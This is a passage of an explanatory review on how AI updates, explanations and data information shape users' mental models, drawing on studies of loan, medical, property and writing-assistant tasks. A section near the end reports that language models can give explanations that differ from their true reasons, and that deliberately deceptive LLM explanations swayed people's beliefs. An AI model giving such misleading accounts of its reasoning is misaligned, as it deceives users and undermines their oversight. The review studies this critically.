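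Suppose the doctor always overrides the program for patients who live alone. New errors among those patients do her no harm, so the update can still be locally compatible for her, but a colleague who trusts the program there will make mistakes. Developers rarely know what each user believes, so they usually have to aim for global compatibility. Few updates achieve it completely, and the compatibility score measures how close an update comes:

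compatibility score = cases both versions get right / cases the old version got right

The readmission update scores 930/950, or about 0.98. This is the lowest score possible for two versions with these accuracies, because all 20 of the new version's errors are new. The workshop paper states that the score is 0 when all the errors are new, but under its formula the score is 0 only if the new version fails on every case the old one got right. A highly accurate update will therefore score well even if users don't expect any of its errors.

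Later research mostly counts "negative flips", cases that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) defines the negative flip rate as the share of all cases that are negative flips, which here is 20/1,000, or 2%. Some later papers instead divide by the number of cases the old version got right, which gives one minus the compatibility score.

### Penalising new errors

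Developers normally train a new version without regard to which cases the old one got right. A common training objective is the log loss. If p is the AI's estimated probability that a patient will return, and y is 1 for a patient who did return and 0 for one who did not, the loss for that patient is

L = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

The loss is small when the AI gave a high probability to what happened. Bansal and colleagues add a penalty, D, which they call dissonance. It equals L for cases the old version got right and 0 for all others, and training then minimises

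L + λD

The weight λ sets the extra loss for a new error. Suppose the new version gives a patient a 0.2 probability of returning, and the patient returns. The loss is 1.61, using natural logarithms. With λ = 2, it rises to 4.83 if the old version was right about this patient and stays at 1.61 if the old version was wrong. Training therefore gives three times the weight to cases where users could rely on the old version.

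Bansal and colleagues tested whether ordinary training produces compatible updates by training one version of an AI on 200 examples and a second on 5,000. They did this for three prediction tasks, with both logistic regression and a small neural network. They measured performance as the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that the AI ranks a randomly chosen positive case (such as a patient who died) above a randomly chosen negative one.

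| Task | Type of AI | Performance, old → new | Compatibility score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 → 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Credit risk | Logistic regression | 0.72 → 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Credit risk | Neural network | 0.70 → 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 → 0.77 | 0.40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 → 0.84 | 0.76 |

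The score of 0.40 means that the new version was wrong about 60% of the patients the old one had got right. If the old version was right about more than 62.5% of all patients, the new one must have made more wrong yes-or-no predictions overall, even though it ranked patients better. Going from 200 examples to 5,000 is a bigger change than most updates to a finished product, so these scores are probably lower than a hospital would see.

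When the researchers added the penalty and raised λ, compatibility at first improved with little loss of performance. Near the top of the range, further gains in compatibility reduced performance noticeably more. The researchers also tried penalties that made the new version imitate the old one's probabilities, but these did worse on all three tasks because the old version's confidence was often not worth copying.

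Bansal and colleagues tested how updates affect people using the Marvin game, in which players learn when to accept a simulated AI's advice. Halfway through 150 rounds, Marvin's accuracy rose from 80% to 85%. Some players got a compatible update, in which the new errors were a subset of the old ones. For example, Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares instead of all blue squares. Others got an incompatible update, after which Marvin failed on objects it had previously got right. Players did better after the compatible update than with no update, and worse after the incompatible one.

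The stakes made this result likely. A perfect player could gain only 15 cents from the better Marvin in the remaining 75 rounds, less than the 16 cents lost by accepting one new error. The loss was also temporary, because performance settled again as players learned the new pattern. A player who lost 80 cents while relearning would need 400 rounds to earn it back, at a fifth of a cent per round. An incompatible update can therefore be worthwhile if people will use the AI long enough and the errors they make in the meantime are tolerable.

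### Updates to language models

Average accuracy can stay almost the same after an update even when many individual answers change. In *MUSCLE*, Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024) trained successive versions of several openly available language models for particular tasks and compared their answers. On a multiple-choice test of language understanding, replacing Llama 1 with Llama 2 raised accuracy from 72.7% to 72.9%. Yet 10.3% of all answers went from right to wrong, and about as many went from wrong to right. The compatibility score, which is the share of the old model's right answers that the new model also got right, was about 0.86.

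Their remedy is an adapter, a small set of extra weights added to the new version. During training, the adapter learns from the old version's output wherever its own prediction is wrong, and from the new version's output everywhere else. This cut the new errors from 10.3% to 6.1% of answers and raised accuracy to 79.5%, perhaps because the adapter combined knowledge from both versions. Compatibility therefore doesn't always reduce accuracy, but it did when the old version was very poor. On a set of maths problems that Phi 1 solved 3.4% of the time and Phi 1.5 solved 30.0%, the adapter lowered the newer system's score to 27.0% and removed hardly any new errors.

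Echterhoff and colleagues also argue that when an updated AI would still get a case wrong, it should give the same wrong answer as before, because users may have found ways to cope with it. This makes sense for mistakes that users recognise, but keeping a mistake the same doesn't help users who have never noticed it.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for a way to spot new errors as they happen. They studied six updates of open language models, all of which raised average accuracy but also introduced new errors. On one multiple-choice test, the new version's low confidence was a good warning sign among questions the old version had got right. Across all questions, it was little better than guessing. The stronger result is hard to use in practice, because a hospital using the AI on new patients doesn't know which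 cases the old version would have got right.

Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old version. This produced a clear gain in one of three trials, where the score rose by 1.8 percentage points on a test of 164 programming problems, or about three problems. They had also chosen the warning signal after seeing the results. So users and developers can't currently rely on an automatic warning of new errors.

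### What users notice

People may not notice an update, even when it greatly changes the results. In *What Lies Beneath?* (Mohanty, Lim and Luther, 2023), 252 people used face recognition to search for matches to Civil War portraits. Each person did eight searches, and the researchers randomly chose an old or a new system for each search without telling participants. The old system returned an average of 378 candidates and the new one 20. After every search except the first, participants judged whether the system had changed since the previous search, while the screen showed the number of results for both. They were right 48.9% of the time. They reported a change in 57% of the cases where there was one and in 62% of the cases where there was not.

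A doctor might do better than these participants, who did not have a year of experience to compare with. But the participants also gained little from the better system. They found 63% of the correct matches in its results, compared with 56% of those in the old system's results, and were no better at avoiding false matches. These figures understate the benefit somewhat because they leave out correct matches that the old system never retrieved.

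Mohanty and colleagues then followed ten regular users of a photo identification site who knew there was a new system and could switch between it and the old one. Over two weeks, they preferred the new system for 54 photos, the old one for 27, and both together for 19. Nobody had told them how the systems differed, so they came up with their own theories, some of them contradictory. Some thought the old system was slower, although both took the same time. One suspected the new system had started reading the writing on the photos.

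A public example is OpenAI's replacement of GPT-4o, which had been ChatGPT's default language model for over a year. OpenAI removed GPT-4o at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025, restored it after protests, and retired it from ChatGPT in February 2026 with about two weeks' notice. For *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, Wu (2026) collected 61,846 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o. Among posts that gave a reason, 37% mentioned trust or an ongoing relationship, 31% the style and quality of its answers, and 28% the lack of an equivalent replacement. Only 11% mentioned personalised support or ways of working built up over time.

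The posts all carried the campaign's hashtag, so they don't show how typical these users were. They are also weak evidence about decision-making. About 41% of the reasons concerned relationships or what GPT-4o was like to talk to, another third concerned users' rights or the public interest, and none of Wu's categories is specifically about knowing when GPT-4o was wrong. Some users were in a situation closer to the doctor's. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes people who had built GPT-4o into their creative work and for whom a more capable system did not make up for the lost fit.

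Between the two removals, OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch to another language model in the middle of a sensitive conversation, regardless of which model the user had picked. This is worse for a user's mental model than an announced replacement, because someone who doesn't know which model produced an answer can't tell which model to judge by it. Even after an announced update, users are likely to apply old beliefs to the new version, since they carry beliefs about an AI from one task to an unrelated one.

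### Choosing a remedy

Penalising new errors requires nothing from users. But it leaves some new errors in place without showing where they are, and it can limit how much the new version improves. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), protecting an AI's performance on existing categories can make it worse at newly added ones. Echterhoff and colleagues warn that a new version could also inherit the old one's biases.

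Telling users about the update works better if they see what has changed. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), 280 people corrected an AI that moved around a grid collecting balls, then judged whether each update had improved it. Some saw the old and new versions side by side on the grid they had just corrected, and others saw them on the grid where the two versions' scores differed most. When an update had made the AI worse overall, those shown the grid with the largest score difference recognised this 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for the others. People often assumed an update had helped, even after seeing both versions on the grid they had just corrected.

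A hospital's AI supplier could run both versions on past patients and show doctors the cases where the new one does worse. Changes in the AI's explanations are no substitute for this comparison. *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023) found that when explanations changed after an update, people's trust could change but their tendency to follow the advice did not.

Retraining users is the most complete remedy. In the readmission example, a doctor who learned to recognise the 20 new errors would be back at 100%, and would have to override the program for only 20 patients instead of 50. However, Bansal and colleagues doubt that retraining is always practical. Updates may come too often for busy experts or change too much at once, and developers may be unable to describe the changes in terms people understand. Penalising new errors makes retraining easier because users have less to relearn.

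A hospital can also refuse the update. Whether this is wise depends on how many of its doctors know the old version's errors. With the update, a new doctor who follows every recommendation improves from 95% to 98% accuracy, while the experienced doctor falls from 100% to 98%. If everyone belongs to one of these two groups, keeping the old version gives better decisions only when experienced doctors handle more than 60% of the patients. That share is hard to reach, since only half the participants in Mozannar and colleagues' 2021 experiment worked out where a much simpler AI failed, even with teaching. The case for the new version also gets stronger as staff leave and those who remain learn its errors. Delay is therefore best justified as a temporary measure that gives the supplier time to find the new errors and the doctors time to learn them before any patient depends on the new version.

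## How explanations change users' beliefs about the AI and the task

A record of successes and failures shows users how often an AI is right, but not why it recommends what it does. Many systems therefore add an explanation to each recommendation. An explanation can improve or worsen both the user's model of the AI and their domain model.

### One loan application, five explanations

Suppose a man who earns €3,000 a month applies for a loan. He pays €1,200 a month on other debts, missed one payment last year and started his job eight months ago. The bank's AI estimates a 35% risk that he will default and recommends refusal. A loan officer makes the final decision.

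If the AI is simple enough, a loan officer can read its rule, such as refusing anyone whose debt payments exceed 35% of income and who has missed a payment in the past two years. She can predict its recommendation for the next applicant without running it, and see that the rule ignores why somebody missed a payment. But she may wrongly conclude that risk jumps at 35%, when someone at 36% is hardly riskier than someone at 34%. The rule will also mislead her if it is only a simplified description of a more complicated AI, because some recommendations won't follow it.

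A feature-importance chart shows how much each input contributed to the prediction. For one loan applicant, it might start from the average default risk of 12%, add 14 points for his debts, 11 for a missed payment and 3 for a new job, and subtract 5 for his savings, which gives 35%. *Expl(AI)ned* (Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz, 2023) describes the two most popular methods, SHAP and LIME. SHAP estimates how much each input adds to the prediction. LIME creates slightly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the AI's predictions for them. The two methods can produce different numbers for the same applicant, and a small change in the inputs can alter the explanation considerably while the prediction stays the same. The loan officer learns which inputs mattered most for this applicant, but she may wrongly conclude that paying off his debts would cut his risk by 14 points. The chart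 describes the AI's calculation, not what causes people to default.

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have altered the recommendation. Here, the AI would have recommended approval if the applicant's debt payments had been below €1,050. This shows the officer one point where the recommendation changes and gives the applicant a target. But the AI would also have recommended approval if he had never missed a payment, and an officer who sees only the first explanation may think the missed payment made no difference.

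The system could instead show three past borrowers whom the AI treats as similar to him, two of whom defaulted. The officer might notice that both defaulters lost their jobs when the same factory closed, which is irrelevant to his case. But the examples could also mislead her into thinking his risk is two in three, when the AI's estimate is 35%.

A language model could write that his commitments are heavy for his income and that the missed payment suggests he is already struggling. This version is the easiest to read, and she can ask follow-up questions. But he might have missed the payment because he was changing banks, so "already struggling" is a guess that reads like a finding. The paragraph also may not describe how the system reached its recommendation at all.

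### Teaching people how a system works before they use it

An explanation can also describe how a whole system works before people use it. Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2012), in *Tell Me More?*, gave 62 people an internet radio that chose songs for them. Users could steer it by rating songs, saying what was wrong with one, or telling it to prefer or avoid certain kinds of music. Everyone had a 15-minute tutorial on the controls, and 30 had another 15 minutes on how the system worked, including how it measured the similarity of two artists and where its descriptions of music came from. Participants then used the radio as they liked over five days.

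To measure mental models, the researchers asked six multiple-choice questions before and after the days participants spent using the radio. Each question described a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and asked which of four actions would best achieve it. Confident answers counted for more, whether right or wrong. The group that had learned how the system worked scored higher both right after the tutorial and at the end. Using the radio didn't significantly change either group's average score, but it made the other group more confident. Their rating of their own understanding rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, almost level with the 5.3 of the group that understood the system better.

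*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* calls this study perhaps one of the cleanest comparisons of an explanation with no explanation. It is good evidence that a 15-minute tutorial can give ordinary users a sounder mental model that lasts for days. The evidence that this helped them control what the radio played is weaker. The group with the extra tutorial was not significantly more satisfied with its playlists, and people with higher final mental model scores were no more satisfied either.

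Instead, participants whose scores rose most over the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the radio had been worth the effort. Within the group given the extra tutorial, those who improved most also made more adjustments. These links are modest. Improvement accounted for only about 7% of the variation in whether the effort seemed worthwhile, and with six questions, some of any change in score is luck. The people who improved most also spent less time with the radio. Kulesza and colleagues interpret this as efficiency, but their measure included listening time, so it could equally mean that those people enjoyed the music less.

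The extra tutorial didn't seem to discourage anyone. Participants who received it reported no more mental effort than the others. They complained that the radio was "simplistic" or "annoying", while the other group more often found it "confusing" and "complex".

### How feature charts change the weight people give to facts

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz studied what people learn about the task itself from explanations. In their first experiment, 607 people decided whether to lend money to strangers. Participants could keep 10 units or lend them, ending up with 20 if the borrower repaid and nothing otherwise. Lending therefore paid off on average when the chance of repayment was above 50%. The borrowers were real people who had chosen whether to repay in an earlier study.

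Participants saw ten traits of each borrower, such as how agreeable, patient or competitive the person was. They made ten decisions alone, then 20 with an AI's prediction of whether the borrower would repay, then the first ten again without the AI. For the 20 decisions with the AI, one group also saw a LIME chart showing how each trait had affected the prediction. Nobody learned whether a borrower had repaid until the end.

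At first, participants gave the most weight to agreeableness. The charts showed that the AI hardly used this trait and relied mainly on competitiveness, which lowered the predicted chance of repayment, and patience, which raised it. While the charts were on the screen, participants shifted their weights to match on all three traits. Once the charts were gone, they still gave more weight to competitiveness and patience than at the start, but went back to weighing agreeableness as they had before. They kept only the changes that fit their existing beliefs. People who saw only predictions showed no significant lasting change in how they weighed any trait.

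The charts also made decisions worse:

| What participants saw | Correct decisions before the AI | Correct decisions with the AI | Correct decisions after the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and charts | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

The damage during the middle part came from decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the AI predicted that one of them would repay, participants with charts refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for participants without charts. Nearly every refusal was a mistake, since the two groups' decisions were right 53.5% and 78.9% of the time. The AI had already counted competitiveness against these borrowers, and its prediction was still that they would repay. People who saw a long negative bar for the trait seem to have counted it a second time. The loan officer could do the same if she saw 14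 points for debts, found his debts worrying, and marked him down again.

In the second experiment, Bauer and colleagues gave 153 professionals from the German property industry a more familiar task, estimating asking prices for flats in Frankfurt and Cologne. The participants priced eight flats with no help, with an AI's price, or with an AI's price and SHAP values for three features: the city, a balcony and the local share of Green voters. Before and after pricing the flats, they set sliders to show how much they thought each feature added to or took off the price per square metre.

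Experts who saw explanations changed their beliefs about each feature by an average of €299. Those who saw only the AI's price changed theirs by €165, and those without help by €166. Seeing a series of good price estimates therefore had no measurable effect on experts' beliefs about what drives prices. The larger change among experts who saw explanations fits Holstein and Satzger's suggestion that a mechanism meant to reveal the AI's reasoning can also change the domain model.

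When experts were highly confident in a belief, they learned more from explanations that agreed with it. An extra €100 in the displayed contribution was associated with a final belief about €45 higher when the explanation pointed in the same direction as the expert's belief, compared with about €15 higher when it pointed in the opposite direction. When experts were less confident, agreement made no reliable difference.

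Bauer and colleagues call this confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that supports a belief and discount evidence against it. That may be too harsh on the experts. Someone who has sold flats for 20 years has some reason to doubt an explanation in which a balcony lowers the price, and trusting a source less when it contradicts something you know well is consistent with Bayes' rule. This defence is weaker for the lay participants, because the researchers deliberately chose traits about which people would have no strong opinions.

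The experts then priced one flat in Chemnitz without help. Chemnitz is a smaller eastern city with a very different housing market. In Frankfurt and Cologne, the explanations had shown a gap of about €1,265 per square metre between districts with many Green voters and those with few.

| What the experts had seen earlier | Few Green voters | Many Green voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | €4,752 | €5,231 | €479 |
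| AI's price only | €5,141 | €4,600 | −€541 |
| AI's price and explanations | €3,140 | €6,092 | €2,952 |

The experts who had seen explanations applied what they had learned to a different city, where the effect on their estimates was more than twice as large. Each expert priced only one flat there, so the averages are rough, and the evidence is weaker for districts with many Green voters than for those with few. Their estimates were also not reliably further from the true prices. Still, users can evidently carry a belief from an explanation into decisions where no AI is present and nobody is checking for its influence.

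### Right answers with wrong reasons

In the property experiment, the explanations at least described the AI's calculations. In *Don't Be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the advice is right but the explanation is wrong. They asked 160 people in the United States to classify pictures of Art Nouveau, Art Deco and Georgian buildings by style. Participants classified six pictures alone, twelve with or without help, and another six alone. The AI's answer was always right. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and for one group the researchers had it write wrong ones, which pointed to visible parts of the building but described features of another style.

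| Help in the middle part | Correct with this help | Correct alone afterwards | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| AI's answer | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Answer and right explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Answer and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

The paper's abstract concludes that wrong explanations impaired people's ability to do the task alone, but the paper's results don't support this. Afterwards, people who had read wrong explanations scored two points lower than those who had seen only the AI's answers, a difference that chance could easily produce. They scored nine points lower than those who had read right explanations, but this difference was also not statistically significant. Their own scores had improved by about 11 points since the first six pictures.

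The researchers also point out that this group's accuracy fell sharply once the AI was gone. But accuracy fell about as much among people who had received answers without explanations, and every group with an AI had lost advice that was always correct.

Participants' written descriptions of each style give better evidence of harm. Those who had read wrong explanations wrote significantly worse descriptions than those who had seen only the answers. A language model graded the descriptions, and its grades agreed well with those of two human raters. It seems that people can learn to recognise a style from correctly labelled pictures while believing a false account of what defines it. They would do well on typical buildings. They might do badly on an unusual one, or when teaching a colleague, although the experiment tested neither.

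### Accepting more advice, right and wrong

An explanation should help people accept more right advice and less wrong advice, but sometimes it increases acceptance of both. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2021 experiment by van der Waa and others in which example-based explanations could increase overreliance. In the property and lending experiments, people clearly used the content of the charts, but an explanation may also persuade people just by being there.

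An example with made-up numbers shows why this is hard to detect. Suppose the officer answers 100 yes-or-no questions with AI advice. Because each question has only two possible answers, rejecting wrong advice gives the right answer.

| Explanation | Accepts right advice | Accepts wrong advice | Correct decisions if the AI is right 80 times | Correct decisions if the AI is right 40 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
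| None | 70% | 40% | 68 | 64 |
| Persuasive | 85% | 55% | 77 | 61 |
| Informative | 85% | 25% | 83 | 79 |

With the good AI, the persuasive explanation raises her accuracy by nine points without making her any better at telling right advice from wrong. A company that tested only the quality of decisions would consider the explanation a success. The harm would appear later, when the AI is mostly wrong about a batch of unusual applicants.

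But explanations don't always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had done well or badly in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received "bogus" explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect how the AI had reached its prediction. Fewer of these participants followed the AI. They tended to go with their own intuition, which is easier with pop songs than with an unfamiliar medical scan. The charts in the lending experiment also made people reject the AI more often, which was a mistake in that case.

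An explanation might make users more likely to accept all advice, right or wrong, partly because they notice it without studying it. Zana Buçinca and colleagues offer indirect evidence in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). They tested cognitive forcing, which means designing an interface so that people have to think before accepting advice. The interface might ask for the user's own answer first, delay the recommendation, or show it only on request. Cognitive forcing reduced overreliance significantly more than simply showing an explanation with the recommendation. If people had been examining the explanations closely, forcing them to think should have changed little.

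The experiment found a trade-off between how well people performed with a system and how much they trusted and liked it. People with a high need for cognition, who enjoy effortful thinking, benefited the most, although they are probably the least likely to skip an explanation anyway.

Cognitive forcing also takes time. If the loan officer handles 40 applications a day, a 30-second wait before each recommendation adds up to 20 minutes. That is worthwhile if it prevents one bad mortgage, but not if she spends the day on small overdrafts. If she has to answer before seeing the recommendation, she may also cling to her answer. And cognitive forcing doesn't teach her where the AI fails, so if she has no way of knowing whether a refusal is justified, waiting 30 seconds won't help.

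### A language model's account of its own reasons

A method like SHAP calculates its chart from how the AI's predictions respond to its inputs. A language model generates its explanation as text, just as it generates its answer, with no guarantee that the explanation describes how it reached that answer. Eigner and Händler (2024), in *Determinants of LLM-Assisted Decision-Making*, list among the risks of taking advice from language models that the system may offer a rationalisation that differs from the true reasons for its output. Spitzer and colleagues cite other research from 2024 which found that a language model's explanation of its own classification can differ from the process that produced it.

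Suppose a language model recommends refusing a loan mainly because of the applicant's postcode, but its explanation mentions only his debts. The loan officer can check that his debts are high, but not that they were the main reason for the recommendation. Even if every sentence in the explanation is true, it may leave her with a false model of the AI, and she will then misjudge how it treats an applicant from the same postcode who has no debts.

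Some systems write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is a somewhat better guide to how the system reached its answer than an explanation the user asks for afterwards, because only text written before the answer can influence it. But the earlier text can also leave out something that affected the answer.

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) reports that explanations a language model wrote to deceive changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did. Trusting AI less, or being more inclined to reflect, did not necessarily protect people. They did find an explanation less credible when it didn't support its conclusion, so deceptive explanations are hardest to resist when their conclusions follow logically from a false premise.

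Fluency doesn't help users judge whether an explanation is right, because a language model writes just as smoothly when it is wrong. In the architecture experiment, the right and wrong explanations were equally fluent and at most three sentences long, and the two groups' average trust in the AI differed by less than two points on a 100-point scale. Long explanations can also mislead. A page of reasons gives the loan officer more details to confirm, and each one she confirms may make her more confident, even if none of them has much to do with whether the applicant will repay.

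### Understanding a writing assistant without catching its errors

Explaining how a language model works doesn't necessarily make people better at supervising it. In *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026), 48 people who knew little about AI writing tools spent about 20 minutes writing a job application letter with an assistant that suggested the next sentence on request. Half watched a four-minute video on how to use the assistant. The other half watched a nine-minute version that also explained how a language model continues the text, how the system filters the results, and how the user's instructions change the suggestions. The researchers put a spelling or grammar mistake that was easy to spot and fix into two of every five suggestions.

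The longer video taught people how the assistant worked. For example, 79% of those who saw it knew that the system filters suggestions before showing them, compared with 21% of the others. But those who saw the longer video accepted more flawed suggestions, about 3.3 in a 300-word letter compared with 1.8 for the other group, although the researchers had expected them to accept fewer. Their finished letters contained more errors. Independent ratings of the letters' relevance, flow and tone showed no reliable difference between the groups.

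This result is uncertain, partly because the two groups differed in native language. Two thirds of the people who saw the short video were native English speakers, compared with 42% of those who saw the long one. When the researchers took native language into account, the difference in accepted errors was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.073). Their pilot study with eight people also found a difference in the opposite direction, with errors in 11% of the suggestions accepted by people who knew how the assistant worked, compared with 22% for the others.

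If the effect is real, Rismani and colleagues think it may come from overtrust, since people who felt they understood the assistant also found it somewhat easier to use. Another possibility is that people who learned from the video that the assistant filters its suggestions may have assumed that the filter removes mistakes, when it removed only duplicates and blocked content. In this way, an accurate explanation of how a system works can give people a false belief about how well it works.

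Knowing how the assistant worked probably could not have helped either, because the researchers had placed the mistakes at random and nothing in the longer video indicated which suggestions would contain them. A user has to read a sentence to catch a spelling mistake in it. Most participants in both groups noticed that the suggestions contained errors, so their mental models of the AI were correct on the most important point. Rismani and colleagues reasonably conclude that designers of writing assistants should put less effort into describing how the system works and more into showing users which suggestions are doubtful.

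### When an explanation helps people predict the AI

An explanation improves a user's predictions when it includes information that the user can check and that differs between the cases the AI gets right and those it gets wrong. Suppose an explanation shows the officer that the missed payment added 11 points to the applicant's risk, and she knows that a computer failure at the bank caused the missed payment. She can correct this recommendation and predict that the AI will overestimate the risk of every customer whose payment failed that week. An explanation such as "The applicant's overall profile indicates elevated risk" gives her nothing to check, so it can change only how confident she feels.

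Explanations can also reduce overreliance if they make the AI's advice easier to verify, according to a 2023 study by Vasconcelos, Jörke and others that Spitzer and colleagues cite. For example, a contract summary is easier to check if it points to the relevant clause. Three paragraphs of reasons without a reference may make verification slower, because the user has to check the reasons as well as the answer.

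A bank can test whether the content of its AI's explanations informs its officers. Using past applications, so that no customer is harmed, it can give some officers the real explanations and others plausible explanations taken from different cases. If both groups accept the same recommendations, the content isn't informing them. The explanations in the architecture experiment would at least partly pass this test, because people given wrong explanations made more mistakes than people given right ones, even though the advice was identical. The bank can then remove the explanations and test how well officers predict the AI's errors. This second test should include some applicants for whom a plausible explanation accompanied a bad recommendation.

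## Information about the data behind a recommendation

Besides explaining an AI's reasoning, designers can tell users how the current case compares with others, what data the AI learned from, and how often it has been right. Developers can get most of this information by counting, so it is easier to report correctly than a neural network's reasoning.

### One patient, three kinds of information

Suppose the readmission program estimates that a 96-year-old woman has a 12% risk of being readmitted within a month and recommends an ordinary discharge. Her daughter, who used to sort her tablets, has just moved abroad.

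Statistical context compares the patient with other patients. The screen might show that the hospital discharged 11 people over 95 last year and that four of them, or 36%, came back. That is three times the program's estimate, so the doctor examines the case more closely. But with only 11 patients, the true rate could be from about 10% to 70%, so the figure doesn't prove the program wrong.

A training-data explanation describes the data used to train the AI, including what is missing from them. The doctor might read that only 30 of the program's 40,000 training patients were over 95, and that its data have no field for help at home. The shortage of very old patients makes the estimate less reliable, but doesn't show whether it is too high or too low. Learning about the missing field is more useful, because the doctor knows about the daughter. She can guess that losing the daughter's help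 makes a return more likely, so she arranges a visiting nurse.

Accuracy information helps a clinician decide how much weight to give the recommendation. If she knows only that the program is right for 80% of patients, she will probably accept it, but she will probably check if she knows that it is right for just 60% of patients over 90. The descriptions of AI failures that Cabrera and colleagues tested are this narrower kind of accuracy information.

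Holstein and Satzger expect data contextualization to improve the user's domain model, but there is little evidence on this compared with explanations. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022) surveys user studies of explanations. Only a few relevant experiments have tested information about data, mostly with lay people in a single session.

### Deciding when to use the AI

In *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024, final version 2025), Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues tested two kinds of information separately and together. They asked 240 people in the United States whether each of 12 individuals earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw each individual's age, education, occupation and weekly working hours, and chose whether to answer themselves or delegate the case to an AI. They later answered all 12 cases themselves, so the researchers knew how each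 participant would have done alone.

One group could open charts about the data, which showed, for example, what share of people in an occupation earned more than $50,000. Another could open charts of the AI's accuracy for people with each attribute. A third group had both, and a fourth had neither. The table compares the first three groups with the fourth.

| Charts available | Correct final decisions | Cases delegated, out of 12 | Mental effort, on a five-point scale |
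|---|---|---|---|
| Data | +1.7 points | −0.85 | +0.11 |
| AI's accuracy | +2.5 points | +0.97 | +0.24 |
| Both | +7.2 points | +0.68 | +0.29 |

Only the group with both kinds of chart made significantly more correct decisions than the group with neither, and it did better than each group with one kind. Its gain of 7.2 points is slightly less than one extra correct decision in 12.

The evidence is weaker for the researchers' suggestion that the two kinds of information reinforce each other. The two separate gains add up to 4.2 points, and with about 60 people in each group, chance could easily explain the other three points of the combined gain. The result is a good reason to provide both kinds, but it doesn't prove that either is useless alone.

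Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people need the data charts to judge their own ability and the accuracy charts to judge the AI's. This fits how the groups behaved. People with only the data charts felt better suited to the task and delegated the fewest cases, which hurt their performance because the AI was more accurate than they were. People with only the accuracy charts delegated the most cases but weren't much better at choosing which ones to delegate. People with both delegated nearly as many and got better results.

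Even with both kinds of chart, people and the AI together did not outperform the AI alone, so participants could have done at least as well by delegating every case. The experiment didn't test whether people knew more about incomes afterwards. It also doesn't show how the charts would affect someone who receives a recommendation, because participants delegated cases instead of receiving advice.

In *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) ran two studies of a task closer to taking ordinary advice. In each, 90 people decided whether to land a probe on Mars. Some first saw the satellite positions, the dust storms and the angle of entry. Everyone then saw charts of the proposed landing, made a decision, received the AI's advice and decided again. In the second study, the AI was right only 60% of the time and failed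 under a particular condition that participants had to discover for themselves.

People who saw the conditions first made better decisions before and after the AI's advice, and were better at recognising when the AI would fail. But they had also judged whether the conditions were safe and then learned the AI's answer, which was always right. Some of their advantage may have come from this extra advice.

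Context may help most when it includes information the AI doesn't have. Spitzer and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Nikhil Agarwal and others, in which contextual information improved radiologists' diagnoses but AI predictions did not.

### Explaining training data to lay users

Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, made an early attempt to explain training data to ordinary users. They started from datasheets, documents in which a dataset's makers tell developers how they collected the data and what it contains. Anik and Bunt turned these into short questions and answers, revised them after interviewing 17 people, and tested them with 27 participants, nine of whom had some training in machine learning.

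Each participant read about four imaginary systems. The data behind a bail system and a system for recognising facial expressions had obvious faults, such as small samples and too few people from some groups. The data behind a university admissions system and a speaker recognition system were fairly balanced. On a trust scale from 6 to 42, the median was 26.5 for the systems with faulty data and 31 for those with balanced data, which participants also rated as fairer.

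Some of this difference may be unrelated to the data. The same two systems always had the faults, and people may trust a bail system less than a speaker recognition system regardless of the training data. Also, no group saw the systems without explanations.

The interviews are better evidence that people used the content. Twenty-two of the 27 participants said what they read affected their trust, while the other five said simply having an explanation was enough to raise it. Eighteen found the demographic information most influential. One participant reasoned that an admissions system might not suit an Indian applicant if only 1% of its training data came from Indians. Another had expected a clever algorithm to process the data, and lost some trust in the system after learning that its developers had used Mechanical Turk workers. That is a poor reason to trust the system less, since people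 may label data more accurately than an algorithm would.

Four of the nine participants with machine learning training thought lay users would find the explanations hard, but the lay users mostly called them easy. Nobody tested what the lay users had understood, so it's unclear which group was right. The study also didn't measure decisions, so it can't show whether the explanations would have helped anyone reject a wrong recommendation.

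Later work has not filled this gap. In *EXMOS* (2024), domain experts could change an AI's training data. Information about the quality of the data increased their trust and helped them understand how their changes had affected the system. But more trust is an improvement only if the system is trustworthy. In *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2023) argue that explanations of training data can do harm, as other explanations can, and propose ways to study this.

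### Better estimates of accuracy, same use of advice

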